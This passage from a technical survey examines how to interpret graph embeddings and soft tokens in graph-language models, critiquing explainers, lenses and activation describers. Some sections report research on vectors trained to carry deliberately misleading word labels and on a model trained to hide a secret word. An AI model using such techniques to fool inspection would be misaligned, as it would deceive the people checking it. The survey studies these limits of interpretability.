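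*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. It argues that forcing every embedding to have length one during training rules out the rescaling, but that normalizing the vectors afterwards is too late. The proof overlooks some special arrangements. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. A large and varied collection of embeddings would almost never allow this, so the practical advice seems sound. Fixing the length still doesn't determine the individual coordinates, because rotating a vector changes its coordinates but not its length.

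### When the axes are not arbitrary

An engineer can always rotate finished embeddings and adjust the projector to match. But the original axes may still be special to the encoder that made the embeddings. If they are, an investigator can learn something about that encoder from a coordinate's value.

The axes of an embedding are most clearly special when a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Many networks use one that replaces negative values with zero. An encoder that ends with this function can output (0, 3), but not the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, (−2.12, 2.12). A zero in coordinate 71 then means that one particular unit of the encoder was inactive, and an investigator can look for the papers that activate it. The middle layer of a two-layer projector has special axes for the same reason.

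Sparsity penalties also single out axes. A penalty on the sum of absolute values is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), although both have length one, so training favours solutions that lie along the axes. Statisticians can sometimes recover meaningful axes without such a penalty. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) analyses a decades-old procedure that searches for a rotation that produces a few large entries and many near zero. It proves that, for a broad class of models, the procedure finds the true underlying factors if those factors are themselves sparse. Researchers have rotated word embeddings with a similar aim. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a test of the results in which people see six words, five of them related, and pick out the unrelated one. Rotation discards no information, so a person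 who can't interpret the original axes can try others.

The training algorithm can matter too. Adam, a common one, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradients have been. For a gradient of (3, 4), its first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) on the original axes. Plain gradient descent would move in the same direction both times. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside the query and key weights, so they computed the same function at the start. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. The axes evidently influence which solution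 training reaches, but that doesn't mean any coordinate of the solution corresponds to something a person could name.

Soft tokens also have coordinates, and whether rotating them changes what the language model computes depends on how the model normalises its hidden states. *ARO* (2026) shows that with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size, a model computes the same function if an engineer applies the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the hidden states, from the embedding matrix through every layer to the output. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate and scales each coordinate separately, which *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes breaks this rotational symmetry.

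### Tokens and blocks

Rotating the node embedding leaves each soft token unchanged, so tokens are a more stable unit for assigning credit than coordinates. However, any one of the five tokens usually contains enough information to reconstruct the whole node embedding. If two tokens provide the same information and either is sufficient, deleting them one at a time will make both look useless.

Treating the five tokens as a block removes the duplication and comes closest to the original question of what the embedding contributed. But a block can earn credit merely as a fixed prompt, as the results of Di Francesco and colleagues suggest, without telling the model anything about the paper. A useful division is therefore

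t = t̄ + (t − t̄)

where t̄ is the average token over many papers. Only the difference in brackets can carry information about HarDNN in particular. Both terms survive any rotation of the node embedding.

### Relating dimensions to known properties

Some researchers have tried to give the coordinates names. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *Explaining Node Embeddings*, describe the dimensions of a node embedding using properties that are already familiar from network science. These include a node's degree (its number of links) and its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours link to each other). For a node with embedding y and a list f of such properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they compute an "Explain matrix":

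E = y fᵀ / (‖y‖ ‖f‖)

The entry in row i and column j is yᵢfⱼ divided by the lengths of the two vectors. They read a large entry as a sign that property j defines dimension i.

Shafi and colleagues' training method, XM, adds two penalties to the usual loss of an embedding algorithm. One pushes entries of this matrix towards zero, and the other discourages overlap between its rows. They applied XM to four embedding algorithms on six networks, and the resulting embeddings predicted missing links about as well as the originals. They measure noise by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For an algorithm called SDNE on a network of emails, XM reduced the average nuclear norm from 8 to 1.6.

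The small loss in accuracy is encouraging, but the matrix can't show which features each dimension is connected with. For y = (0.8, 0.1), a scaled degree of 0.9 and a scaled clustering coefficient of 0.3, the rows of E are (0.94, 0.31) and (0.12, 0.04). Degree gets three times the credit of clustering in both rows because this node's scaled degree is three times its scaled clustering coefficient. Every row is a multiple of f, so the same thing happens for any node and any number of dimensions. To connect a dimension with degree, an investigator would have to check whether the two rise and fall together across many nodes.

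The nuclear norms have a similar problem. Shafi and colleagues interpret the drop from 8 to 1.6 to mean that the matrix can be reconstructed from about two simple patterns instead of eight. But a product of two vectors has only one such pattern, and rescaling its entries to the range from 0 to 1 can add at most one more, so the drop more likely means that most entries became small.

The penalties still affect the axes. The overlap between rows i and j is proportional to yᵢyⱼ, so training favours embeddings with only a few large coordinates, and an arbitrary rotation would undo this. With XM on PubMed, the biomedical citation network, dimensions 14, 27 and 28 stood out for papers on type 2 diabetes. The numbering is accidental, though, because another training run could put the same content in other dimensions.

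Papanikou and Pitoura (2026), in *TACENR*, give up on individual dimensions and explain the position of the whole embedding. For a chosen node, the method

1. finds the nodes with the most similar and the least similar embeddings;
2. describes the nodes by their attributes (such as the words in a paper), by structural measures such as degree, and by how close they are to the chosen node in the graph;
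3. fits a linear regression that predicts the similarity of the embeddings from these features.

The features with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Because the similarity is a cosine, the result is the same whatever the rotation.

Papanikou and Pitoura tested the method on an artificial graph in which small house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a larger random network. Local features such as degree and the number of triangles dominated the explanations for nodes in the houses, while a feature reflecting a node's position in the whole graph dominated those for nodes in the larger network. These results are consistent with how the graph was built. On Cora, a citation network, adding the length of the shortest path between two papers improved the fit slightly, and path length became one of the most influential features for every encoder.

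A regression can still credit a feature that the encoder never received. Node2vec, one of the encoders TACENR tests, has no access to a paper's words, and neither does DeepWalk. But papers that cite each other tend to use similar words, so the words would help predict which embeddings are similar. TACENR describes what an embedding correlates with, which is evidence of its content but not of how the encoder produced it.

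One variant of TACENR depends on the choice of axes because it weights each dimension by its variance across the graph when choosing which nodes to compare. For example, if two-dimensional embeddings vary only along the first axis, the first dimension gets all the weight, but after a 45-degree rotation both dimensions get equal weight. On Cora, this weighting reduced the regression's error by 9.6% for one encoder and by only 1–3% for the other four, so an investigator who wants an explanation unaffected by rotation could leave it out with little increase in error for most encoders.

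### Tracing credit back to source nodes

Papers have titles, so a list of the cited papers that shaped a graph token would be far easier to check than a list of coordinates. Most methods for producing such a list work on a graph neural network after it has been trained. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced the best known of them. It looks for a small part S of the graph, and a subset of the node features, that have the highest mutual information with the network's prediction Y:

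MI(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Since the uncertainty H(Y) is fixed after training, the search amounts to finding the part of the graph from which the network makes its most certain prediction. A paper with 20 links has more than a million possible subsets of links. GNNExplainer avoids trying them all by giving every link a weight between 0 and 1, adjusting the weights by gradient descent with a penalty that keeps most of them small, and reporting the links with the largest weights.

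This objective can hide evidence against the prediction. Suppose a network gives HarDNN a 70% probability of being a machine learning paper and a 30% probability of being a security paper, an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. Leaving out one link to a security paper raises the machine learning probability to 95% and lowers the uncertainty to 0.29 bits. GNNExplainer would then favour the version without the link, even though the link strongly affected the original prediction. A compliance officer reading the explanation would see the evidence for the label but not the link that made the network less certain of it.

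Related methods search differently. PGExplainer trains a single network to choose links for many predictions. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer explains only the graph's structure, whereas GNNExplainer also covers node features. SubgraphX searches through subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) points out that explainers using mutual information rely on the assumption that only one region of the graph matters for the prediction and the rest can be removed without affecting it.

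For a graph-language model, the investigator also has to decide what counts as the prediction. If a small classifier attached to the encoder supplies Y, the method explains that classifier, which may use the embedding differently from the language model. Using the language model's answer as Y avoids this, but then every adjustment of the weights requires a pass through billions of parameters. Golgoon and colleagues built MbExplainer for a similar chain, in which a conventional prediction model receives graph embeddings together with ordinary columns of data. It explains the output of the whole chain with a subgraph, the most important node features and the most important extra columns, and calculates a Shapley value for each of the three. Applying this approach to a language model would require an equivalent of the extra columns for the words in the prompt.

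Credit can also go to named features of the nodes. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) use a gradient-based method in *GRAFT* to rank the input features that a graph neural network relies on for each class. Their test is better than most because they knew part of the correct answer. They added an artificial yes-or-no feature that was present in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of all other nodes, retrained the network, and checked whether the feature appeared in the ranking. It was among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. It also appeared in the rankings of other classes, in some cases all of them. This may be partly because the rankings use absolute values, so a feature whose absence indicates a class also counts as important for that class.

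GRAFT needs named inputs, such as the presence of a particular word. In *Open Graph Benchmark*, each paper's input is an average of word embeddings, so tracing credit back to the encoder's inputs only reaches more unnamed coordinates.

### Ex-GraphRAG and exact credit

Because a graph neural network mixes neighbours' vectors, its output has no ready division among nodes. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replace the graph encoder in G-Retriever with one that processes each node separately and adds up the results:

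output = σ( Σⱼ cⱼ f(xⱼ) )

cⱼ = Σᵢ ρ(1 / (1 + d(j, i))) / n(j, i)

Here xⱼ is the text embedding of node j, and f is a small trained network that takes the whole embedding as input, since its individual coordinates have no meaning alone. The distance d(j, i) is the length of the shortest path between nodes j and i, and n(j, i) is the number of nodes at that distance from i. The trained function ρ sets how influence changes with distance, and σ is a function applied last, to the total. The credit of node j is its term cⱼf(xⱼ), which doesn't have to be estimated because the encoder already calculates it.

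In a line of three papers, A–B–C, f is 2, 0.1 and 1 respectively, and ρ is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at one step and 0.2 at two steps. Adding up the distance terms gives A and C a factor c of 1.45 and B a factor of 2. The credits are 2.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 1.45 for C, which sum to 4.55.

Even here, a node's credit can differ from the effect of removing it. Removing B leaves no path between A and C. If unconnected nodes have no influence on each other, both factors fall to 1 and the total falls to 3, a drop of 1.55, which is almost eight times B's credit. The division is exact for the graph as given, but the factors depend on which other nodes are present.

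Kor Sade and colleagues tested the system on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph, with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. The system retrieves nodes one step away from its starting points in the single-hop setting and up to three steps away in the multi-hop setting. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is correct. GAT, GCN and GIN are three standard graph neural networks.

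| Setting | Additive encoder | GAT | GCN | GIN | Additive encoder, top 25 nodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 0.285 | 0.297 | 0.291 | 0.292 | 0.257 |
| Multi-hop | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.341 | 0.212 |

The additive encoder comes close to the best alternative in the single-hop setting. In the multi-hop setting it trails GIN by 14%, so the abstract's claim that it matches opaque encoders is too strong. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between nodes that a sum can't represent. They report no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

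Kor Sade and colleagues examined one question in detail, about which tablets or capsules act on the protein MAPK1. Three proteins, MAPK1 itself and two related ones, had about 60% of the total credit, and the great majority of the roughly 200 retrieved nodes had very little. Yet keeping only the 25 nodes with the most credit reduced Hits@1 by 27.6% in the multi-hop setting and by 9.8% in the single-hop setting. They conclude that nodes with little credit connect the important ones, much as B does in the line of three papers.

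That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. As in *G-Retriever*, the prompt also contains the retrieved graph as text, and the pruning removed the low-credit nodes from that text. The question about MAPK1 asks for medicines, but the three highest-credit nodes are proteins. If the correct medicines were among the deleted nodes, their names were missing from the text, whether or not any bridge was missing. A better test would prune the encoder's graph and leave the text alone, or compare the top 25 nodes with 25 chosen to keep the graph connected.

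The claim of exactness also covers only part of the system. The credits add up inside σ, but a nonlinear projector and a fine-tuned language model come after it. Suppose the projector outputs only the amount by which a total exceeds 3. In the example with three papers, it outputs 1.55. With just the terms for A and C, it would output 1.35, but with either term alone it would output 0, so there is no longer a single correct way to divide the result between them.

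The published formula also has a gap, because f produces a single number, whereas a projector would normally work from a vector. If f produces vectors in practice, the contributions still add up exactly, but each must then be converted to a single score, and the scores may not add up. For example, if the score is the vector's length, (3, 0) and (−3, 1) score 3 and 3.16, but their sum, (0, 1), scores only 1, so two nodes could both rank as highly important even though their contributions mostly cancel out.

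The credits are still useful for finding faults. If they fall mainly on nodes unrelated to the question, something went wrong in the retrieval or the encoder. If they fall on the right nodes but the answer is wrong, the projector or the language model is more likely at fault. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model could have taken it from the text. Kor Sade and colleagues don't test any configuration without the graph token, so the scores don't show whether it helped.

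LLaGA offers a similar division without a special encoder, because each of its graph tokens comes from one paper or from padding. Each token corresponds exactly to its source until the language model's first attention layer, which starts to mix the tokens.

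## Translating an embedding into words

Knowing which paper a graph token came from doesn't reveal which of the paper's properties the token encodes. Some methods try to describe a vector's content in words, either by comparing the vector with others whose meaning people already know or by having a language model write a description.

Readable output is not enough to show that such a method works. In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch (2022) imagine an algorithm that names each coordinate of an embedding with a random English word. The names are readable, and a classifier that uses the renamed coordinates gives exactly the same answers as before, but a reader learns nothing about the embedding from them.

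### Comparing a vector with known vectors

Krojer and colleagues fit the comparison methods, which they call lenses, into one scheme. It starts with a vector h to interpret and a list of descriptions, each of which has a reference vector rⱼ. An investigator then

1. computes a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every reference vector;
2. selects the few reference vectors with the highest scores;
3. reads off their descriptions.

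The simplest reference vectors are the rows of the language model's embedding matrix, scored by cosine similarity. This *nearest-word* reading may return irrelevant words for soft tokens, because training on answers doesn't push the tokens towards word embeddings.

The *logit lens* multiplies an earlier hidden state by the output matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into logits, and so skips the remaining layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, trace the method to the fact that every hidden state is a partial sum of the final one. Suppose the matrix has the row (2, 0) for "learning" and (0, 3) for "security". A hidden state of (1, 0) gives these words logits of 2 and 0, so the lens returns "learning". If the remaining layers add (0, 1), the final logits are 2 and 3, and the model predicts "security".

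At a soft token's position, these logits predict what comes next, which may differ from what the token represents. Krojer and colleagues give an example from a picture containing written words, where the logit lens returned "potato" at a patch for which their own method returned "couch". In graph-language models, the loss covers only the answer, so the model isn't directly trained to make sensible predictions at the graph tokens.

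Krojer and colleagues' own method, LatentLens, compares h with word vectors taken in context. They ran 2.99 million short picture descriptions through the language model and stored hidden states from eight of its layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry in each layer. The score is again cosine similarity, and the description is the matching word with its sentence. For a patch showing a church tower, one result was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

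The choice of reference vectors affects how an embedding is interpreted, as an invented example in two dimensions shows. Let the embedding h be (0.6, 0.8). In the embedding matrix, "network" has the row (1, 0) and "the" has the row (0, 1), so their cosines with h are 0.6 and 0.8 and the nearest word is "the". After several layers, the word "network" has the vector (0.7, 0.71) in a sentence about image recognition and (0.9, −0.44) in a sentence about canals. Their cosines with h are 0.99 and 0.19. Comparing h with words in context therefore gives a clear reading, "network" as used in image recognition, where comparing it with isolated words gave only "the".

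### How readable image tokens are

Krojer and colleagues tested the three lenses on 15 vision-language models, which receive soft tokens made from image patches (*visual tokens*). Six were existing models. The team built the other nine by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the projector, on detailed captions. GPT-5 judged the lenses' output for patches from 100 images per model. For each patch, it received the picture with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, plus a lens's top five words, and counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was related.

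| Lens | Reference vectors | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest word | Rows of the embedding matrix | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the output matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from several layers | 68% |

These are averages over all models and layers, and individual results vary widely. The logit lens did poorly in early layers but reached 60–80% in the late layers of models built on OLMo, an open language model. LatentLens scored 86% on one existing model, Molmo-7B-D, but only 33–35% on two larger ones. For Molmo-72B, nearest-word reading reached 70% and LatentLens 78%, so the older method sometimes works nearly as well.

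To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict 84.4% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.68

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is about 51% given these figures. The judge therefore agreed with people far more often than expected by chance, though it disagreed with them on about one case in six.

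The standard is lenient, since a word could count even if it was only loosely associated with the patch or described something elsewhere in the picture. About 65% of the accepted readings named something visible in the patch, 19% named a related concept and 16% named something elsewhere.

Two further experiments by Krojer and colleagues help show how much of the 68% reflects real content. In the first, they trained a model only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and the remaining readings were the same few generic words, such as "background" and "upper". Since GPT-5 accepted such words for 38% of the tokens, some of the readings in the main experiment may be equally uninformative. In the second experiment, GPT-5 accepted readings for about 12% of tokens when the model had only 100 steps of caption training. The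 stored captions were the same, so a collection full of visual words can't by itself produce a high score.

The exact words are also less stable than the percentages suggest. When the researchers retrained a projector from a different random start, only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same on average, although the new ones were similar in meaning. A label such as "belfry" is therefore best taken as a sign that the token is related to towers.

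The most useful finding for interpreting other soft tokens is that visual tokens entering the language model were usually most similar to word vectors from its middle layers. With the SigLIP image encoder, most of the input tokens' nearest neighbours in OLMo came from layer 8. In Qwen2, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was in.

Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder, which adds context to visual tokens before they reach the language model. These tokens therefore match words that the model has partly processed better than entries in its dictionary. A word embedding, by contrast, starts out the same in every sentence, and the model's early layers change it a great deal as they add context. By the fourth layer, the cosine similarity between a word's hidden state and its original embedding was often below 0.4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above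 0.8 into the middle layers.

A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that a vector has no content that people could name. In the nine models the researchers built, fewer than 20% of the tokens were interpretable with nearest-word reading whenever the language model was Qwen2, while most were interpretable with LatentLens.

### Applying the lenses to graph tokens

Krojer and colleagues suggest trying LatentLens on soft prompts, speech and reasoning that a model carries out in vectors, but they don't mention graph tokens. Other researchers have read TEA-GLM's graph tokens with the logit lens, and an investigator could also read them with LatentLens, though the results with images suggest some adjustments.

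The sentences would have to come from paper abstracts or a similar source, since the method can only return words in its collection. The collection could be fairly small. LatentLens found 67% of visual tokens interpretable with 1% of the stored vectors, and 72% with the full set on the same three models.

A harder problem is that graph tokens can share a large component, as G-Retriever's do. Suppose two such tokens are (10, 0.8) and (10, −0.8). Their cosine is 0.987, and both have a cosine of 0.997 with a reference vector along the first axis, so any lens would probably give them the same label. Subtracting the average token, (10, 0), leaves (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), which point in opposite directions and could have different neighbours. But the language model never receives these remainders on their own, so it is harder to justify using their similarity to a word vector as an interpretation.

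The training task probably matters as well. The experiment with "top" and "bottom" suggests that tokens trained on one-word answers will be less readable than tokens trained on prose. If so, LLaGA would be a better candidate for LatentLens than a model trained only to name subject areas, because LLaGA's training includes reproducing a paper's text.

An investigator can also apply the three steps before the projector, if the source encoder accepts text. Simhi and Markovitch embed the names of Wikipedia categories with the same encoder that embedded the sentence they want to interpret. For "This is now a very contagious virus", the three nearest categories were viruses, disease outbreaks and virus taxonomy. This method would work for the text vectors that LLaGA takes as input, but not for DeepWalk vectors, because DeepWalk can't embed category names.

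Simhi and Markovitch tested the labels more strictly than by asking whether a word seems related. Three graduate students saw only the top three categories for a document and chose which of two classes it belonged to. The researchers compared the students' majority vote with the output of a classifier that used the original embedding. They picked about 20 documents per dataset so that the classifier was wrong on roughly half, which meant that a student who always picked the true class would match it only about half the time. The vote matched the classifier on 85% and 80% of documents in two news datasets, and on 65% in each of two others. The samples are small, but in the news datasets the labels evidently reflected the embedding itself, including whatever caused the classifier's errors.

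### Having a language model describe the vector

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained the Embedding Language Model (ELM) to write text directly from an embedding. It was trained to write about things that a list of nearby words can't express much about, such as how a film differs from its sequel or why a paper sits between two fields.

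Their data came from MovieLens, which contains 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users. A text encoder turned each film's plot descriptions and reviews into an embedding. A large language model, PaLM 2-L, received the film's title and wrote texts for 24 tasks, such as a summary, a negative review, or a comparison with another film. ELM was trained to produce the same text from the same prompt, with the embedding in place of the title. A two-layer projector, which the researchers call an adapter, converted the embedding to one soft token. They trained the adapter alone for 20,000 steps, then the whole model for 300,000. A second version learned to write user profiles from embeddings computed only from each user's ratings.

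To test whether a text o fits the embedding w that produced it, they embed the text again and measure

semantic consistency = cos(P(o), w)

where P is the text encoder. Summaries scored 0.91, and the lowest score, for describing what a film has in common with similar films, was 0.77. Their other measure, behavioural consistency, tests whether the text is useful for prediction. For a user profile, a separate system ranks films using only the profile, and the researchers compare this ranking with the user's own ratings. People also rated the film texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries scored 0.87 for agreement with the plot, but descriptions of the similarities between two films scored only 0.37.

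Semantic consistency is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the descriptions of two unrelated films typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85, a score of 0.91 would mean little. Semantic consistency can also miss errors, since naming the wrong murderer in a summary would barely change its embedding. Behavioural consistency is a more demanding test because a profile has to contain enough detail to separate films the user liked from films they didn't.

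ELM might also recognise a famous film from its embedding and fill in the plot from its earlier training on text. The description would then be true of the film but would contain details that the embedding doesn't. Tennenholtz and colleagues partly address this problem with hypothetical films. They averaged the embeddings of other films with that of *Forrest Gump* and asked ELM to describe the midpoint, which matched no real film it could recall. ELM's texts were more consistent with the midpoint than texts by GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L. The comparison favours ELM, because the other models worked from words instead of the vector, but it shows that ELM can do more than identify films.

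An ELM for citation graphs could describe a node embedding in the same way. Its description would show what a model trained to interpret embeddings can extract, but a graph-language model that receives the same embedding may extract much less, or something different.

### Describing a hidden state

Other methods try to describe the language model's own hidden state at a given position and layer. The position could be that of a graph token. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the model to interpret its own hidden states without further training. It runs the original prompt and copies one hidden state, then runs a second prompt that contains five placeholder tokens and a request to summarise the message. At the third layer, it replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the copied one, and the model then generates text.

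Once a model has begun a sentence, it can continue it plausibly without any help from the copied vector. SelfIE therefore includes a relevance score for each word tᵢ in the description:

relevance = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the probability of "Mount" is 0.60 with the vector and 0.01 without it, its relevance is 0.59. If the probability of "attraction" is 0.85 with the vector and 0.84 without it, its relevance is 0.01, and the model probably predicted the word from the rest of the sentence. The score is also useful for graph tokens. However, a low score doesn't show that the information is missing from the vector. "Everest" would also score low, because it is easy to predict after "Mount".

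In a test on short descriptions of text-based game worlds, SelfIE had to choose which of two states an object was in. Its accuracy was 60–80%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A probe trained on 100 labelled examples had similar accuracy.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines two related methods. *Patchscopes* also inserts a single hidden state into a second run. The describer can be a different language model, but then an investigator has to train a mapping between the two models' vectors. Researchers fine-tune a describer on *LatentQA*, a dataset of questions and answers about hidden states, so that the describer can answer new questions. This describer receives the hidden states of every token in the original prompt.

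Most later describers extend the LatentQA approach. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) adds classification tasks and a task of predicting the surrounding text from hidden states. It reports that the additional data consistently improved results, even on questions very different from anything in training. In one demonstration, the describer named the secret word "tree" from the hidden states of a model trained to hint at the word without ever saying it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in both the LatentQA data and the text-prediction task. It proposes using better conversations, hidden states from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger inserted signal.

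### What the describer could have guessed

A model may describe an embedding fluently and correctly without using the vector, because it can also draw on the wording of the question and what it learned in training. Li and colleagues designed several controls to separate these sources.

They first used a standard test in which the describer has to complete facts, such as a country's currency, from the hidden states of a model that has read the country's name. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question but no hidden states.

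| Language model | LatentQA describer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, the model did at least as well without the hidden states as with them, so success on this test doesn't require information about how the model processed the text. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from hidden states. Answers based on its reconstructions were about as accurate as the LatentQA describer's on most question types. A describer could therefore implicitly recover the text and then answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* raises the same concern about evaluating newer describers.

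In another experiment, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target model, but not the describer, on their biographies. When the attributes matched common associations with the people's names, the LatentQA describer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

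They also tested the reverse case, training the describer on made-up people whom the target model knew nothing about. The LatentQA describer still gave the "right" attributes between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of this. The higher scores suggest that the describer recognised the name in the hidden states and answered from its own training.

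The scores of zero are less conclusive than they look, because the target's hidden states may have contained little about the attributes for any method to describe. On a larger set of made-up people, a simple probe trained on the target's hidden states recovered the attributes only 18–38% of the time.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to embeddings from another model. Li and colleagues wanted to learn something about a language model beyond the text it had read, so recovering the text didn't help them. But someone who wants to know what a node embedding contains would find it useful to learn that it holds most of the paper's abstract. The concern about the describer's own knowledge still applies in full. A describer that recognised HarDNN from its embedding could list the paper's likely references from memory even if the embedding contained nothing about citations.

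A swap is a good basic control. Suppose a describer receives HarDNN's title and graph tokens and writes "a machine-learning paper about the reliability of neural networks". Anyone could have guessed most of that from the title. An investigator can keep the title, insert the tokens of another paper and check whether the description changes accordingly. Across many papers, a simple measure is

dependence = accuracy with the right tokens − accuracy with another paper's tokens

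where both accuracies count statements that are true of the paper in the title. If 80% of the statements are true with the right tokens and 70% with the wrong ones, at most a small part of the description's accuracy comes from the vector. Choosing another paper from the same subject area makes the test harder, because the describer then has to get more than the general topic from the tokens.

If the prompt includes the abstract, asking for the subject area is a poor test of whether the describer uses the vector. Asking about the topics of neighbouring papers is better, but the describer may know which papers usually cite each other. To rule this out, the investigator could randomly change some of the citations, recompute the embeddings with the same encoder, and ask about the new neighbours. A describer that answers correctly must then be using the vector, since the new links don't appear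 in anything it has read.

### Soft prompts with misleading neighbours

The strongest reason to distrust word labels is that researchers have trained vectors to have the wrong ones. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a soft prompt, which tells a frozen language model what task to do, could work well for one task while its nearest words spelled out something unrelated.

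They chose five classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive, and 62 target texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. They then trained a prompt p for every combination by minimising

L(p) + γ · distance(p, target text)

The first term is the usual task loss. The distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and the word embeddings of the target text, and its weight, γ, is usually 0.01.

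On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words had a 98% overlap with the target text. Across the five tasks, the prompts typically reached an overlap of at least 94% and lost less than 2% of their accuracy. The nearest words to a prompt that classifies film reviews could therefore form an instruction for an unrelated task, or even a piece of code.

This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. Suppose "great" has the embedding (1, 0) and "code" has (0, 1). Khashabi and colleagues find the nearest word by dot product, which makes "great" the nearest word to both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6). If a later layer responds only when the second number exceeds 0.5, the two vectors have different effects. With thousands of dimensions, vectors that have the same nearest word can differ in far more ways.

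Khashabi and colleagues trained these misleading neighbours on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. The effect was also weaker for short prompts. Accurate prompts of four vectors overlapped with the chosen text by less than 60%. It might be equally difficult to reproduce an arbitrary text with TEA-GLM's five graph tokens or G-Retriever's single one. But the effect grew with the size of the language model, and even the largest models tested were very small by current standards. The main results came from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

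Later research has moved away from single nearest words but has not settled what a soft prompt means. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, propose interpreting a soft prompt as a combination of readable prompts. This allows for vectors that lie between words, but a combination can fit a vector without being informative, because with 32,000 word embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, the same vector can usually be written as a weighted sum of words in infinitely many ways.

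The LatentLens results are more encouraging. Krojer and colleagues' loss contained no term for similarity to words, so the visual tokens came to resemble relevant words because the projector learned to support captions. A deliberately misleading label is therefore unlikely in ordinary systems, but still possible. Someone could add a penalty that pulls a token towards unrelated words in context, as Khashabi and colleagues did with the embedding matrix. A bank that relies on such labels to check embeddings from an outside supplier would have to consider that risk.

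A label can accurately describe what an embedding contains even if the language model doesn't use that content. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their readings relate to a model's behaviour. SelfIE's relevance score measures whether the vector affects the description, not whether it affected the original answer. In the invented system that sorts 1,000 papers by topic, a describer could correctly report each paper's year of publication and pass the swap test, even though the system ignores the year.

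## Information that is present, attended to or used

Without changing an embedding, an investigator can look for signs that a language model uses it. A probe might recover a paper's topic from its embedding. The model might give the embedding a large share of its attention, or the embedding's hidden state might contain unusually large numbers. These signs don't establish that the model's prediction depends on the embedding. To test that, the investigator has to change the embedding and check whether the output changes.

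### A token with every sign of importance

Suppose a small model has one attention step and reads only a graph token and a text token. Their hidden states are (3, g, 0) and (0, 0, t), where g and t are each +1 for a machine-learning paper and −1 for a security paper. The attention score is the first number of the hidden state, so the graph token gets a weight of e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95 and the text token gets 0.05. The value that attention passes on is the third number. The final position therefore receives

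0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × t = 0.05t

and the model answers "machine learning" if this is positive.

A probe on the graph token would recover the topic every time, because the token's second number, g, encodes it. The token also receives 95% of the attention and has the largest activation in the model. Yet changing g never changes the output, which depends entirely on the text token, which receives the other 5%. High attention and recoverable information can also occur separately. If the graph token were (3, 0, 0) for every paper, it would receive the same attention but contain nothing to recover. If it were (0, g, 0), the probe would still work, but the token's share of attention would fall to 50%.

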